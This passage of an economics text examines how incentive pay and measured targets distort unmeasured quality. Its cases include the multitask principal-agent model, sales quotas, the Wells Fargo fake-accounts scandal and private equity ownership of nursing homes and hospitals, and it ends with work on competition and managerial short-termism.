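The standard model of the problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Take a bank employee who spends *t*₁ hours a day selling new accounts and *t*₂ hours helping customers with the accounts they already have. The bank can count the accounts she opens, *x*, which on average is one for each hour of selling. It cannot measure her help. It pays her *a* + *βx*, where *a* is a fixed wage and *β* is a bonus per account. The effort costs her *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which depends only on her total hours, so on an average day she is left with

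*a* + *βt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If she moves an hour from helping to selling, her total hours stay the same and her bonus rises by *β*. She gains even if *β* is one cent, so she stops helping altogether. If *β* is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task and will divide her day as the bank asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so she still works.

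Suppose she is content to work eight hours, and a day of *T* hours costs her the equivalent of 5(*T* − 8)² dollars. The bank gains 120√*t*₁ dollars from *t*₁ hours of selling and 120√*t*₂ dollars from *t*₂ hours of helping. On a fixed wage, the bank asks for four hours of each and gets work worth $480. If it then offers $10 per account, she works nine hours and spends them all selling. She opens nine accounts instead of four, but her work is now worth only $360, and the extra hour costs her $5. Even the best bonus, about $19 per account, yields slightly less than $360 after subtracting what the extra hours cost her. A manager who counted only accounts would think the bonus had more than doubled her output.

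A fixed wage is not always best. If help were worth only a quarter as much, 30√*t*₂, the fixed wage would produce about $350, and the $19 bonus would do slightly better. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that fixed pay is best in a case where the job is worthless without the unmeasured work.

The result is also less extreme if hours are not perfectly interchangeable. An employee who gets tired of selling all day will keep doing some of the other work. When she does some of both and does not mind risk, the best bonus is

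*β* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the firm of a little more measured and unmeasured effort. *C*₁₂ is how much harder another hour of help becomes when she sells more, and *C*₂₂ is how much harder it becomes when she helps more. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of help she drops for each hour of selling she adds. In the example, the ratio is one and an extra hour of either task is worth $30, so the best bonus is zero. If selling made helping easier, perhaps because she learned more about her customers, the ratio would be negative and a large bonus would be a good idea.

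The model can explain some puzzling contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that builders often earn a reward for finishing on time in commercial construction but rarely in home remodeling, although delays are miserable for homeowners. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can reward speed without getting shoddy work. (Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible reason, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through.)

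### Bonuses with a deadline

The bonus in this model is the same for every account. Many real schemes pay a higher rate once an employee's sales for the quarter or year pass a threshold, which gives her a reason to change the timing of sales.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for signs of this in the sales of manufacturing firms. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, so he could separate the effect of a deadline from seasonal effects such as Christmas. Compared with the middle of the fiscal year, sales were higher at the end and lower at the beginning. Some of the rise may be honest extra effort before the deadline, but we can't tell from company totals how much, or what the bunching costs.

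*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) uses data on individual deals at a large business software vendor to estimate the cost of its incentives. The vendor's commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5 percent on the first $1 million and 15 percent after that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million earns $52,500 on a $350,000 deal if it closes this quarter, but only $17,500 if it closes early in the next one. She could offer the customer another 10 percent off to sign now. This would cost her employer $35,000 in revenue and her only $5,250 in commission, so she would still earn almost $30,000 more than if she waited.

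Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, and that the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) reports that the data covered 412 salespeople over seven years, with about 1,100 deals a year averaging around $350,000. On those figures, the loss would be roughly $23 million to $31 million a year. The estimate covers only the cost of bad timing. A steep commission may also make people sell harder or attract better salespeople, so we can't conclude that the vendor would have made more money with a flat rate.

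Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modeled the behavior of every sales agent at a contact lens manufacturer and simulated what each would sell under other pay plans (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). Agents who saw no chance of meeting the current quota had a reason to save effort for the next period. In the simulations, the firm made more profit without quotas.

Supervisors with quotas may also distort decisions about staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used payroll data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to a personal quota. These managers had a reason to keep weak salespeople, presumably because a vacant post brings in no sales, and to lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive accounts for 13 to 15 percent of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers.

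### Goals in executives' contracts

Boards set targets for chief executives too. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) compared these goals with the results that firms later reported. The 2016 draft covers 5,810 awards at 974 firms between 1998 and 2012. Far more firms narrowly beat their goal than narrowly missed it, especially when the goal was for earnings and when the award depended on a single goal.

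Most of these awards did not jump in value at the target, so the payout alone does not explain the clustering. The draft reports that boards set higher goals after a good year, which gives executives a reason not to beat a goal by much. It also reports that chief executives who missed their goals were more likely to lose their jobs.

Firms that just beat a goal for earnings per share had higher accruals and lower research spending than firms that just missed. Those that just beat a profit goal had lower selling and administrative expenses. The researchers acknowledge that these differences, like those around analysts' forecasts, are not causal. They also cannot rule out that some executives work very hard when a goal is within reach. If a board sets its goal near the analysts' forecast, the two pressures are hard to separate.

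The clustering just above the target disappeared when the goal was to outperform other firms. An executive can't aim just above a target that nobody will know until her competitors have reported their results.

### Wells Fargo

The best-documented case of a sales target going wrong is that of the American bank Wells Fargo. Its branches tried to sell each customer as many products as possible, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned after the scandal, describes goals that rose nearly every year. Executives expected only half the regions to meet these goals, so they called them "50/50 plans". Managers ranked branches and employees against one another, and in some places they phoned several times a day to ask about sales.

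Some staff responded by opening accounts without asking the customer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) cites the bank's own analysis, which found that between May 2011 and July 2015 employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorized. Fortune's *The Wells Fargo Fake Accounts Scandal Just Got a Lot Worse* (2017) reports that a later review, covering January 2009 to September 2016, raised the total to about 3.5 million. These are counts of suspicious accounts, and nobody has established how many were unauthorized.

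The bonuses were modest. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Employees who admitted misconduct mostly blamed pressure from their managers and seldom mentioned bonuses. They had some incentive to say so, but the directors found other evidence that supported their account. In the model, *β* therefore has to include whatever else depends on the number, such as promotion or keeping one's job. Abolishing the bonus would not have changed much if the bank had kept firing people who missed their goals.

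The bank did try to measure quality. From the early 2000s it tracked the share of new accounts that customers put money into, on the theory that people fund the accounts they want. The share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, as the sales goals became harder to meet. But once sales credit depended on funding, some employees briefly moved a customer's money into the new account to make it look used, as Goodhart's law would predict. Others entered false phone numbers so the bank could not survey customers who might complain. One regional head told a district manager to keep funding above the required 87.5 percent but warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100.

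The goals also trapped the branches in a way that resembles Stein's model. Each year's goal started from the previous year's sales, including the useless accounts, so branches had to open even more of them to show growth. One witness said that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business, was "scared to death" that ending a January sales drive would hurt sales for the whole year.

Senior managers had plenty of warning. A 2004 internal memo counted 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. The bank responded with training and dismissals, including about 5,300 for improper sales practices between 2011 and 2016. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned in 2013 that the branches were dismissing about 1 percent of their staff for this each year, he took it as a sign that the other 99 percent were behaving well.

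The practice ended only under outside pressure. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed it in 2013, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued in May 2015, and in September 2016 the bank agreed to pay penalties of $100 million, $35 million and $50 million (CFPB 2016). Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches on October 1, 2016. In 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion, and the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* dates the gaming from 2002 to 2016.

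The directors blame the sales goals, and the timing supports them. Quarterly allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in spring 2007 to 1,469 at the end of 2013, then fell to 958 by early 2016 after the bank eased the goals. But the bank also tightened its monitoring after 2013, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from easier goals.

The suspicious accounts added little to the average number of products per customer, a figure Wells Fargo was proud of. The bank reported an average of about six, and removing all the unfunded and potentially unauthorized accounts would have lowered it by at most 0.04. The known fees on the suspicious accounts and cards in the regulator's order came to about $2.4 million. The bank paid more than $3 billion in penalties over the accounts, and the scandal also damaged its reputation.

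### When targets help

Defenders of targets can reply that people also work harder when their pay depends on measured output. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) documents a clear example at Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windshields. In the mid-1990s Safelite switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum. Because Safelite introduced the change gradually, Lazear could compare the same person's output before and after while allowing for months when demand was high everywhere. Output per worker rose by 44 percent, and profits rose too. About half of the gain in output came from the same people installing more windshields, and much of the rest came from a change in who worked there. Safelite did not assign the new pay at random, so another cause is possible, but it would have to have affected the installers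 at the same times as the new pay.

Safelite's installers could have rushed and done bad work. But a badly fitted windshield soon causes problems, and the company knew who had fitted it and could make that person fix it without extra pay. Most of what Safelite wanted from an installer was therefore either counted in the number that determined pay or easy to check. At Wells Fargo, a customer might not notice an unwanted account for years, and the employee might have left by then. Annual turnover among branch staff was at least 30 percent from 2011 to 2015.

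Checks on quality work only if employees cannot easily fake them. A banker could fake a funded account in a few minutes, but an installer has no such way around the requirement that a windshield keep out the rain. When Wells Fargo replaced its sales goals, it raised base pay and tied the remaining incentives to customer service and retention. Those measures are closer to what the bank wants, but its staff had already shown they could tamper with a customer survey.

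The shape of the reward also affects whether people game it. Safelite paid for each additional windshield, so an installer had little to gain by moving a job from one month to the next. Gopalan (2017), who also worked on the study of executives' goals, recommends that boards avoid sudden changes in pay at a target, use several measures and judge executives against other firms. Several measures help only if it is hard to satisfy them all with one trick, but at Wells Fargo the same trick could satisfy both the sales and funding figures.

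If a firm can't measure the important part of a job, it can sometimes divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should give the easily measured tasks to one employee with strong incentives and the rest to another on steadier pay. The bank in the example could have one person sell accounts and another help customers, but it would still need to monitor the seller.

A firm can also let the worker own the long-run result. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their restaurant's sales revenue and pay its costs from that, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. The franchisee can safely have such a strong incentive to sell because she also loses if the restaurant runs down, whereas a salaried manager with the same incentive could neglect the restaurant and then leave.

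## What happens to quality nobody measures when owners press for profit?

Like franchisees, private equity funds have a strong incentive to raise profit, but they don't keep the companies they own. They buy them, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. A fund may therefore gain from cutting something that neither customers nor the next buyer can see, even if the cut does damage that a permanent owner would have to live with. American health care is a good place to look for such damage because researchers can count deaths.

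### How a buyout makes money

Suppose a fund buys a nursing home company for $100 million, using $25 million from its investors and $75 million in loans that the company itself must repay. If the fund sells the company five years later for $120 million, the investors make $20 million, ignoring interest, which is an 80 percent return on a company whose value rose by 20 percent. If the value drops to $60 million instead, the investors lose all their money, but the lenders bear the other $15 million of the loss. The fund's managers usually receive 20 percent of the gains but do not have to pay 20 percent of the losses. Gupta, Howell and colleagues note in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021) that funds typically hold a company for three to seven years, because most must return their investors' money within ten.

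A buyer who values companies at ten times their annual profit will pay $10 million more for one that has cut its staffing costs by $1 million a year. He would pay less if he could see that care had become worse and that patients would eventually go elsewhere, as Jensen argued about the stock market. If he can't see the decline, the fund selling the company gains from the cut.

A fund can also take money out of a company before it sells it. It can charge the company management fees, or sell the company's land and buildings and pass the cash to investors. The company then pays rent to use them. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought HCR ManorCare, the largest nursing home operator in the United States, for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the real estate for $6.1 billion. ManorCare eventually could not pay its rent and interest, and entered bankruptcy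 proceedings in 2018.

### Quality that no contract covers

In most markets, customers discourage bad service by leaving, but nursing home patients are often frail or confused. The government also provides 75 percent of the average American nursing home's revenue. In the figures Gupta and colleagues cite, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, paid about $515 a day per patient, and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, paid about $209. Neither amount depended on the quality of care. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and earlier research found that they responded weakly or not at all to published quality scores.

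Henry Hansmann, in *The role of nonprofit enterprise* (1980), used the term contract failure for cases where buyers cannot judge what they received and so cannot hold the seller to its promises. A seller who keeps the profit then has both the opportunity and the incentive to deliver less. A nonprofit is barred from paying its surplus to the people who control it, so they gain less by delivering less. Hansmann thought this explained why nonprofits are common in industries where buyers have trouble judging quality.

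Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled the resulting cost cuts in *The proper scope of government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. Some quality is non-contractible, which means that the buyer cannot write it into an enforceable contract. Suppose a manager puts effort worth *e* dollars into finding savings. She saves *c*(*e*) and does *b*(*e*) of damage to quality that the contract does not mention. Society does best if she stops when

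*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1

At that point, the last dollar of effort saves a dollar after subtracting the damage. A private owner keeps the savings and bears none of the damage, so she continues until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar, or *c*′(*e*) = 1. If another dollar of effort would save $3 and do $4 of damage, she will spend it. A public manager who needs approval for changes and keeps only part of the benefit will cut less, but he also has less reason to think of improvements.

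The owner in this model neglects what the contract omits, much as the bank employee in the multitask model neglects help that her bonus doesn't reward. But every for-profit owner has this incentive. Gupta and colleagues compare private equity only with other for-profit owners, so they test whether private equity's stronger incentives and planned exit do additional harm. They don't test Hansmann's claim about nonprofits.

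### Deaths in nursing homes

Gupta and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The researchers also had records of 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for a short stay, usually to recover after a hospital procedure. About one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

In a simple difference-in-differences comparison, buyouts raised the death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent of the average. But after a buyout, a home's new patients were less likely to have dementia or depression and needed less help with daily activities. Healthier patients should die less often, so the small rise in deaths could understate the decline in care.

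To get around this, the researchers used distance as an instrument, a variable that influences which home a patient enters but should not otherwise affect whether she dies. For each patient, they took the distance to the nearest private equity home and subtracted the distance to the nearest other home. Among the half of patients for whom a private equity home was relatively close, 24 percent went to one, compared with 4 percent of the other half. The two halves were nearly identical in age, sex, marital status and need for help.

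Suppose the death rate is 0.4 percentage points higher in the first half. Only an extra 20 patients in every 100 went to a private equity home because of where they lived, so if the homes caused the whole difference, they raised those patients' risk of death by 0.4 / 0.20, or 2 percentage points. The real calculation uses the same logic but also adjusts for lasting differences between homes and for regional trends. It gave an increase of about 2 percentage points, which is 11 percent of the average death rate.

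Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 2 and 11 percent to the healthier patients. The other possible reason is that the distance method measures the effect on people who choose a home because it is close, and these may be the patients least able to shop around. With some further assumptions, though, the researchers estimate an effect of 2.3 points for the average patient in their sample, so the second reason may not matter much. (The standard error is 1 point, which leaves room for anything from a small effect to a very large one.)

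The simple comparison already adjusts for age, sex and 17 categories of disease. For patient mix to explain nearly all of the gap, the new patients would have to be healthier in ways those adjustments miss, by enough to lower their risk of death by about 1.7 percentage points, a tenth of the average. This is possible because medical records describe frailty poorly, but the size of the required difference is a reason to treat the 11 percent figure as less certain than the direction of the effect.

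The larger estimate implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years if it is applied to every patient in homes owned by private equity. The smaller one would imply fewer than 4,000. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10 percent and the deaths at 20,150, and people still quote those figures.

In Gupta and colleagues' model, the patients who most readily enter a private equity-owned nursing home do worst there, while those most reluctant to enter one would be slightly better off if they did. The researchers suggest that the harm falls on people who know less about the homes they are choosing between, and that more sophisticated patients are unharmed or benefit.

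### What changed inside the homes

After a buyout, nursing homes cut daily care from nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who do most of the bedside work, by about five minutes per patient, or 2.8 percent. They increased daily care from registered nurses, who have the most training and can decide on a patient's care, by about two and a half minutes per patient, or 10 percent. Patients also lost more mobility and reported more pain.

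Nursing assistants help patients move and keep them clean, which prevents infections, so less of their time could mean more deaths. But Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier staffing research that the cut would raise the death rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. That is close to the simple estimate and about an eighth of the estimate based on distance. Either something else caused most of the harm or the larger estimate is too high. Longer stays are one possible cause, because private equity homes were more likely to keep patients beyond 15 days, and Medicare pays in full for the first 20.

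Meanwhile, the homes paid more to owners, landlords and lenders. Management fees rose by about 6 percent, rent by 77 percent and interest by more than 200 percent. Reported profit did not change, so a home's own accounts are a poor guide to what the fund earns from it.

The evidence that the private equity funds' short horizons caused the harm is weak. Ratings and staffing fell more at homes that already had heavy liabilities and at homes bought by funds that specialize in health care. They did not fall significantly more when the fund was older and so closer to having to repay its investors. This test cannot rule out an effect, because all private equity owners have short horizons compared with a family firm. But admissions at the acquired homes rose by 3.3 percent even as care got worse, which suggests that patients did not notice. An owner who planned to keep a home forever would also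 profit from cuts that patients don't notice.

Gupta and colleagues do not conclude that governments should ban these buyouts outright. Funds do not choose homes at random, and some homes they passed over might have benefited from a buyout. Limits on sales could also discourage people from opening new homes. And the same owners might provide good care if the government paid for that instead of for days of care.

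### Hospitals

A 2025 study by Sneha Kannan, Zirui Song and colleagues found harm in emergency care too, where it is harder to cut staff unnoticed. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that the researchers compared 49 hospitals that private equity funds had bought with 293 similar ones, using more than seven million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2009 and 2019. After the purchases, deaths at the acquired hospitals rose by seven per 10,000 emergency visits relative to the others, from a base of 52. The acquired hospitals also cut salary spending by 18 percent in emergency departments and 16 percent in intensive care, and cut their total number of full-time employees by nearly 12 percent.

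Deaths in intensive care did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. This weakens the case that staffing cuts explain the rise in emergency department deaths, since salary cuts in intensive care were almost as deep. However, the acquired hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, especially sicker ones, which may have kept deaths down in their own intensive care units. The researchers found no clear change in the recorded health of emergency patients. They did not compare private equity buyouts with other kinds of takeover, so some of the harm may come from any change of owner.

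An earlier study, *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023), examined complications that patients developed in 51 acquired hospitals. These rose by 25 percent relative to similar hospitals, or about one more complication for every 2,200 hospital stays. Falls rose by 27 percent. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, rose by 38 percent even though the hospitals placed 16 percent fewer of them. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, probably because the hospitals were admitting somewhat younger and better-off patients and transferring more of them, but the difference had disappeared 30 days after discharge.

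Medicare records these complications and pays hospitals less if they have too many, so this aspect of quality was measured. Measuring quality does not protect it if the penalty for letting it decline is smaller than the saving. Patients can also notice some of the decline. BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025) reports that patients rated their care lower after buyouts, and that the gap with other hospitals widened each year.

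These results are harder to excuse because the funds weren't mainly rescuing failing hospitals. Song and colleagues found in 2024 that funds are more likely to buy financially healthy hospitals, which can carry more debt.

### Competition and the five-star ratings

Extra patients are valuable to a nursing home because its building costs the same whether or not the beds are full. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that one more patient costs a home about $160 a day, so even a Medicaid patient, who brings in $209, leaves it about $49 ahead. A home with 100 patients that spends $2 more a day on each would need four or five additional Medicaid patients to cover the expense. It might attract them from a rival across town, but a home with no rival nearby has few patients to gain.

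Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, find that private equity owners respond to this incentive more strongly than other for-profit owners do. They matched 1,001 acquired nursing homes to 4,461 similar homes and measured market concentration within about 10 kilometers of each. They calculated spending on nursing staff by valuing each hour of care at the national average wage for that job. In the most competitive third of markets, buyouts raised this spending by $2.08 per patient per day, or 3.4 percent. In the most concentrated third, total spending did not change, because cuts to other staff offset the added registered nurses. The pattern also held among homes that a fund had bought in the same deal, so it is unlikely to have arisen just because funds bought better homes in competitive markets.

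In December 2008, the federal agency that runs Medicare introduced a five-star rating system to help people compare nursing homes. Each home got separate ratings of one to five stars for staffing, health inspections and other quality measures, plus an overall rating. Quality data had already been online for a decade with little effect on patients' choices, but the stars were easier to understand. One study found that one-star homes typically lost 8 percent of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent.

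The staffing stars depended on the hours of care from registered nurses and the total hours from all nursing staff, so an hour from a registered nurse counted twice. An hour from a licensed practical nurse counted the same as one from a nursing assistant, although it cost about 60 percent more. Relative to similar homes, private equity homes raised spending on registered nurses by $2.21 per patient per day and cut spending on licensed practical nurses by 95 cents, as one would expect under these rules.

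| Effect of a buyout on nursing spending per patient per day | Most competitive markets | Most concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2006 | +$0.49 (not significant) | −$3.40 |
| 2007–2008 | +$1.80 (not significant) | −$0.58 (not significant) |
| 2009 onward | +$2.96 | +$1.58 (not significant) |

Cuts were clearest in concentrated markets before 2007, when politicians and newspapers began to scrutinize the ManorCare deal and others like it. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that regulators could use competition, and policies such as the ratings, to improve what these owners do. The evidence for that is mixed. After the ratings arrived, registered nurses' share of care rose most in competitive markets, as the argument predicts. But total spending rose more in concentrated markets, by about $2.16 compared with $1.17 in competitive ones. These estimates are noisy, but they provide no evidence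 that the ratings raised spending more where patients had more homes to choose from.

### Better care or a better score

Registered nurses improve clinical care, so hiring more of them to raise a star rating can still help patients. After the ratings, care from registered nurses rose by about three and a half minutes a day, while care from licensed practical nurses fell by about two and a half. Whether a patient benefited depends on whether she needed a registered nurse to notice an infection or a licensed practical nurse to bring her medicine on time.

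Medicare's website showed families the star ratings for registered nurses and for overall staffing, but not the rating for total nursing hours. At private equity homes, the rating for registered nurses rose by 0.14 stars relative to similar homes, while the hidden rating for total hours fell by 0.21. The overall staffing rating did not improve, so if the owners were trying to raise it, they failed.

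Other measures do not settle the matter, because some are easier to manipulate than others. Scores for the care of long-stay residents improved by 5.5 percent, but many of these measures come from assessments that the homes' own staff fill in. Results from unannounced health inspections, which are harder to fake, did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Neither did the share of patients who had to return to hospital, which was not part of the original ratings. It is suspicious that the only clear improvement was in the measure easiest to inflate. But real improvements in care could produce the same pattern, because inspection results and hospital returns depend more on chance.

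The staffing figures have a similar weakness, because homes reported their own staffing for the weeks just before an inspection. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that some homes may have learned when the inspectors were coming. Inventing figures is illegal, but a home that expects a visit can legally put more nurses on duty. The researchers assume that any such inflation is unrelated to how competitive a market is. But a home has more reason to inflate its rating where patients compare ratings, so part of the apparent response to competition could be inflated figures rather than more staff.

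Deaths are much harder to manipulate, and the star ratings did not count them.

### Why the studies disagree

Both nursing home studies found that owners increased care from registered nurses and reduced care from all other staff. Gupta and colleagues count hours and find a small overall cut. At the wages Gandhi and colleagues use, the extra registered nurses would cost about $1.50 per patient per day and the other reductions would save between $1.20 and $1.90, so the change looks roughly neutral in dollars. Patients could still wait longer for help getting to the bathroom.

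Differences in competition explain the studies' conflicting results less neatly than Gandhi and colleagues suggest. They argue that private equity lowers quality mainly where competition is weak. But Gupta and colleagues found a larger increase in deaths in urban counties, and cities usually have more nursing homes within reach than rural areas do. Urban location is a crude measure of competition, and nobody has yet repeated the analysis of deaths with the finer measure of local markets, so it is not yet safe to assume that owners who spend more on nurses in competitive markets also save lives there.

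Several earlier studies found little or no harm, but they were less likely to detect it. One followed five nursing home chains in Ohio and did not examine deaths. Others used survey data or only a few deals. Private equity homes also did as well as or better than others during the COVID-19 pandemic, although funds may have owned homes in places where the virus spread differently. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) found that long-term residents of private equity homes had about 13 percent more emergency visits of a kind that good routine care can often prevent, before adjusting for differences between residents.

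The strongest contrary evidence comes from hospitals. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied 257 acquired hospitals and 21 million admissions. After a buyout, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.4 percentage points more than at other hospitals. Deaths from stroke, heart failure, lung disease and pneumonia did not change. More than half of the acquired hospitals belonged to a single chain, HCA, which private equity funds bought in 2006. At the rest, heart attack deaths fell by a similar amount, but the drop was not statistically significant. Kannan and colleagues left HCA out of their 2023 study because that buyout took place before their Medicare data began, so the two studies largely covered different hospitals.

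The studies also examined different kinds of care. A hospital can follow a standard procedure for heart attacks and still have too few staff on the ward to prevent falls. The funds may have improved treatment that managers can standardize while cutting the attention that depends on having enough staff nearby.

A hospital's figures can also improve because it treats different people. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that acquired hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid fell by 12 percent. The hospital's results exclude women who give birth elsewhere, whether their care there is better or worse.

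Private equity ownership may do less harm in doctors' offices. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and a modest fall in emergency visits after funds bought primary care practices. Patients well enough to visit a doctor can usually find another one, which is seldom true of someone recovering in a nursing home.

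## Does competition between firms make managers more short-sighted or less?

After private equity buyouts, nursing homes in the most competitive markets spent more on nurses, while those with few rivals did not. Competition may restrain short-sighted managers in other industries too, but economists have good reasons to expect that it could instead make managers more short-sighted.

### Why it could go either way

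A firm with strong rivals soon loses sales if it falls behind. If a manager cuts research to meet a forecast and customers can easily switch to a competitor's newer product, her firm loses more than a monopoly would. *Product market competition and earnings management* argues that firms under heavy competition may avoid such cuts for this reason. Rivals also make a manager easier to judge. If she blames a bad year on the price of steel, shareholders can check how other firms that buy steel did. *On the nonlinear relation between product market competition and earnings quality* (2019) found that when competition is low, one more rival helps outsiders spot irregular earnings and so deters manipulation, but that this relation changes as competition grows.

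On the other hand, competition makes future profits less secure. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance each year of taking the business for good. At an 8 percent cost of capital, that risk lowers the present value of $100 due in one year by 10 percent, from about $93 to $83, and the present value of $100 due in ten years by 65 percent, from about $46 to $16. Thin margins have a similar effect, because a firm that earns little in good years may not survive a bad one.

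A manager in this position should prefer investments that pay off quickly, because slower ones are worth less to her firm. Competition can therefore lead firms to choose shorter investments without making managers short-sighted, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

### Paying managers to be aggressive

Competition might also lead patient shareholders to want a short-sighted manager. *Managerial Short-Termism and Market Competition*, a conference paper by Xiong (2018), models two firms deciding whether to enter the same new market. Entry costs each firm between nothing and $1 million, and only its own manager knows how much. A firm that enters alone earns revenue of *H*. If both enter, a price war leaves them with no revenue to cover their costs. Before any of this, each firm's shareholders choose the fraction *ω* of their manager's pay that depends on the share price just after she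 decides. The rest depends on the firm's eventual profit.

Investors can see whether a firm enters a market but not what entry costs it. They know that managers enter only when the cost is fairly low, so the share price rises when a firm enters. A manager whose pay depends on that price will therefore enter even when the cost is a little too high. If her firm has no rival, she enters whenever the cost is below 2*H*/(2 − *ω*), where *H* is the value of entry before subtracting its cost and *ω* is the weight her pay puts on the share price. Shareholders want her to enter only when the cost is below *H*, so they set *ω* to zero.

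A rival changes their minds, because if its manager knows that this firm's manager is likely to enter whatever the cost, she will usually stay out. In Xiong's example, *H* is $800,000 and each firm ties either none or 35 percent of its manager's pay to the share price.

| Firm's expected profit | Rival ties no pay to share price | Rival ties 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ties no pay to share price | $99,000 | $6,000 |
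| Firm ties 35% | $243,000 | $79,000 |

Each firm makes more by tying its manager's pay to the share price, whatever its rival does. If only one firm does this, its chance of entering rises from 44 to 87 percent, and its rival's falls from 44 to 11 percent. But if both do, neither deters the other, and each expects to make $79,000 instead of the $99,000 it would expect if neither did. Each manager enters if entry costs $492,000 or less, although against such an aggressive rival it is worthwhile only up to about $406,000.

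Managers in Xiong's model invest too much, whereas Stein's invest too little. As in Bebchuk and Stole's model, investors can see the investment but not how good it is. Xiong's model therefore gives no reason to expect competing firms to skimp on training or customer service, which investors can't see.

The race also depends on each firm knowing how its rival pays its manager. In *Economic consequences of managerial compensation contract disclosure*, Xiong and Jiang (2022) find that if firms do not disclose managers' pay contracts, they reward only long-term results. US companies have had to disclose details of executives' pay since 2006, under a rule that HKUST (2023) says is meant to protect investors.

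Customers gain from the race because price wars become more common. In the example, they gain about $74,000 on average while the two firms together lose $40,000. Xiong warns that the benefit to society depends on special features of the model.

The evidence that firms behave this way is weak. Xiong examined executive pay at 1,845 US companies between 1998 and 2017 and found that it vested sooner at firms whose products were more like their rivals'. But pay took an average of 1.24 years to vest, and only about three weeks less when similarity was one standard deviation higher. For a second measure of competition, industry sales, Xiong reports a difference of almost six months, but the paper's estimates also imply about three weeks. These are correlations, and other differences between competitive industries and the rest could explain them.

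### How much firms invest

Competition can increase how much a firm invests while shortening how long its investments last, or do the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse.

Much of the evidence suggests that firms invest more when they face more competition. *Product Market Competition and Corporate Investment* (2018) found that US firms in competitive industries spend more on both physical capital and research than firms in concentrated ones. It estimates that rising concentration reduced US capital spending by 14 percent, or $110 billion, over a decade. But a promising industry may attract both rivals and investment, so comparing industries can mislead. In *Declining Competition and Investment in the US*, Gutierrez and Philippon studied changes in competition caused by something other than an industry's prospects, such as Chinese imports and large mergers. They found that more competition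 led to more investment, particularly in intangible assets and by industry leaders.

Firms can invest too much or too soon. A firm that faces uncertainty often does well to wait before spending money it can't get back, but waiting is less attractive if a rival may take the opportunity first. *Investment and competition* found that firms in monopolistic industries were slower to invest than those in competitive ones, and that firms with a few large rivals were the fastest. According to *Product Market Threat and Corporate Investment*, even firms already prone to overinvest spent more when rivals threatened their products. *Investment efficiency and product market competition* (2017) found that competition leads firms to gather less information and makes their investments less efficient. These studies don't test Xiong's idea about pay, but their findings are more consistent with competition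 making managers hurry to beat a rival than with it making them careful.

### When rivals encourage innovation

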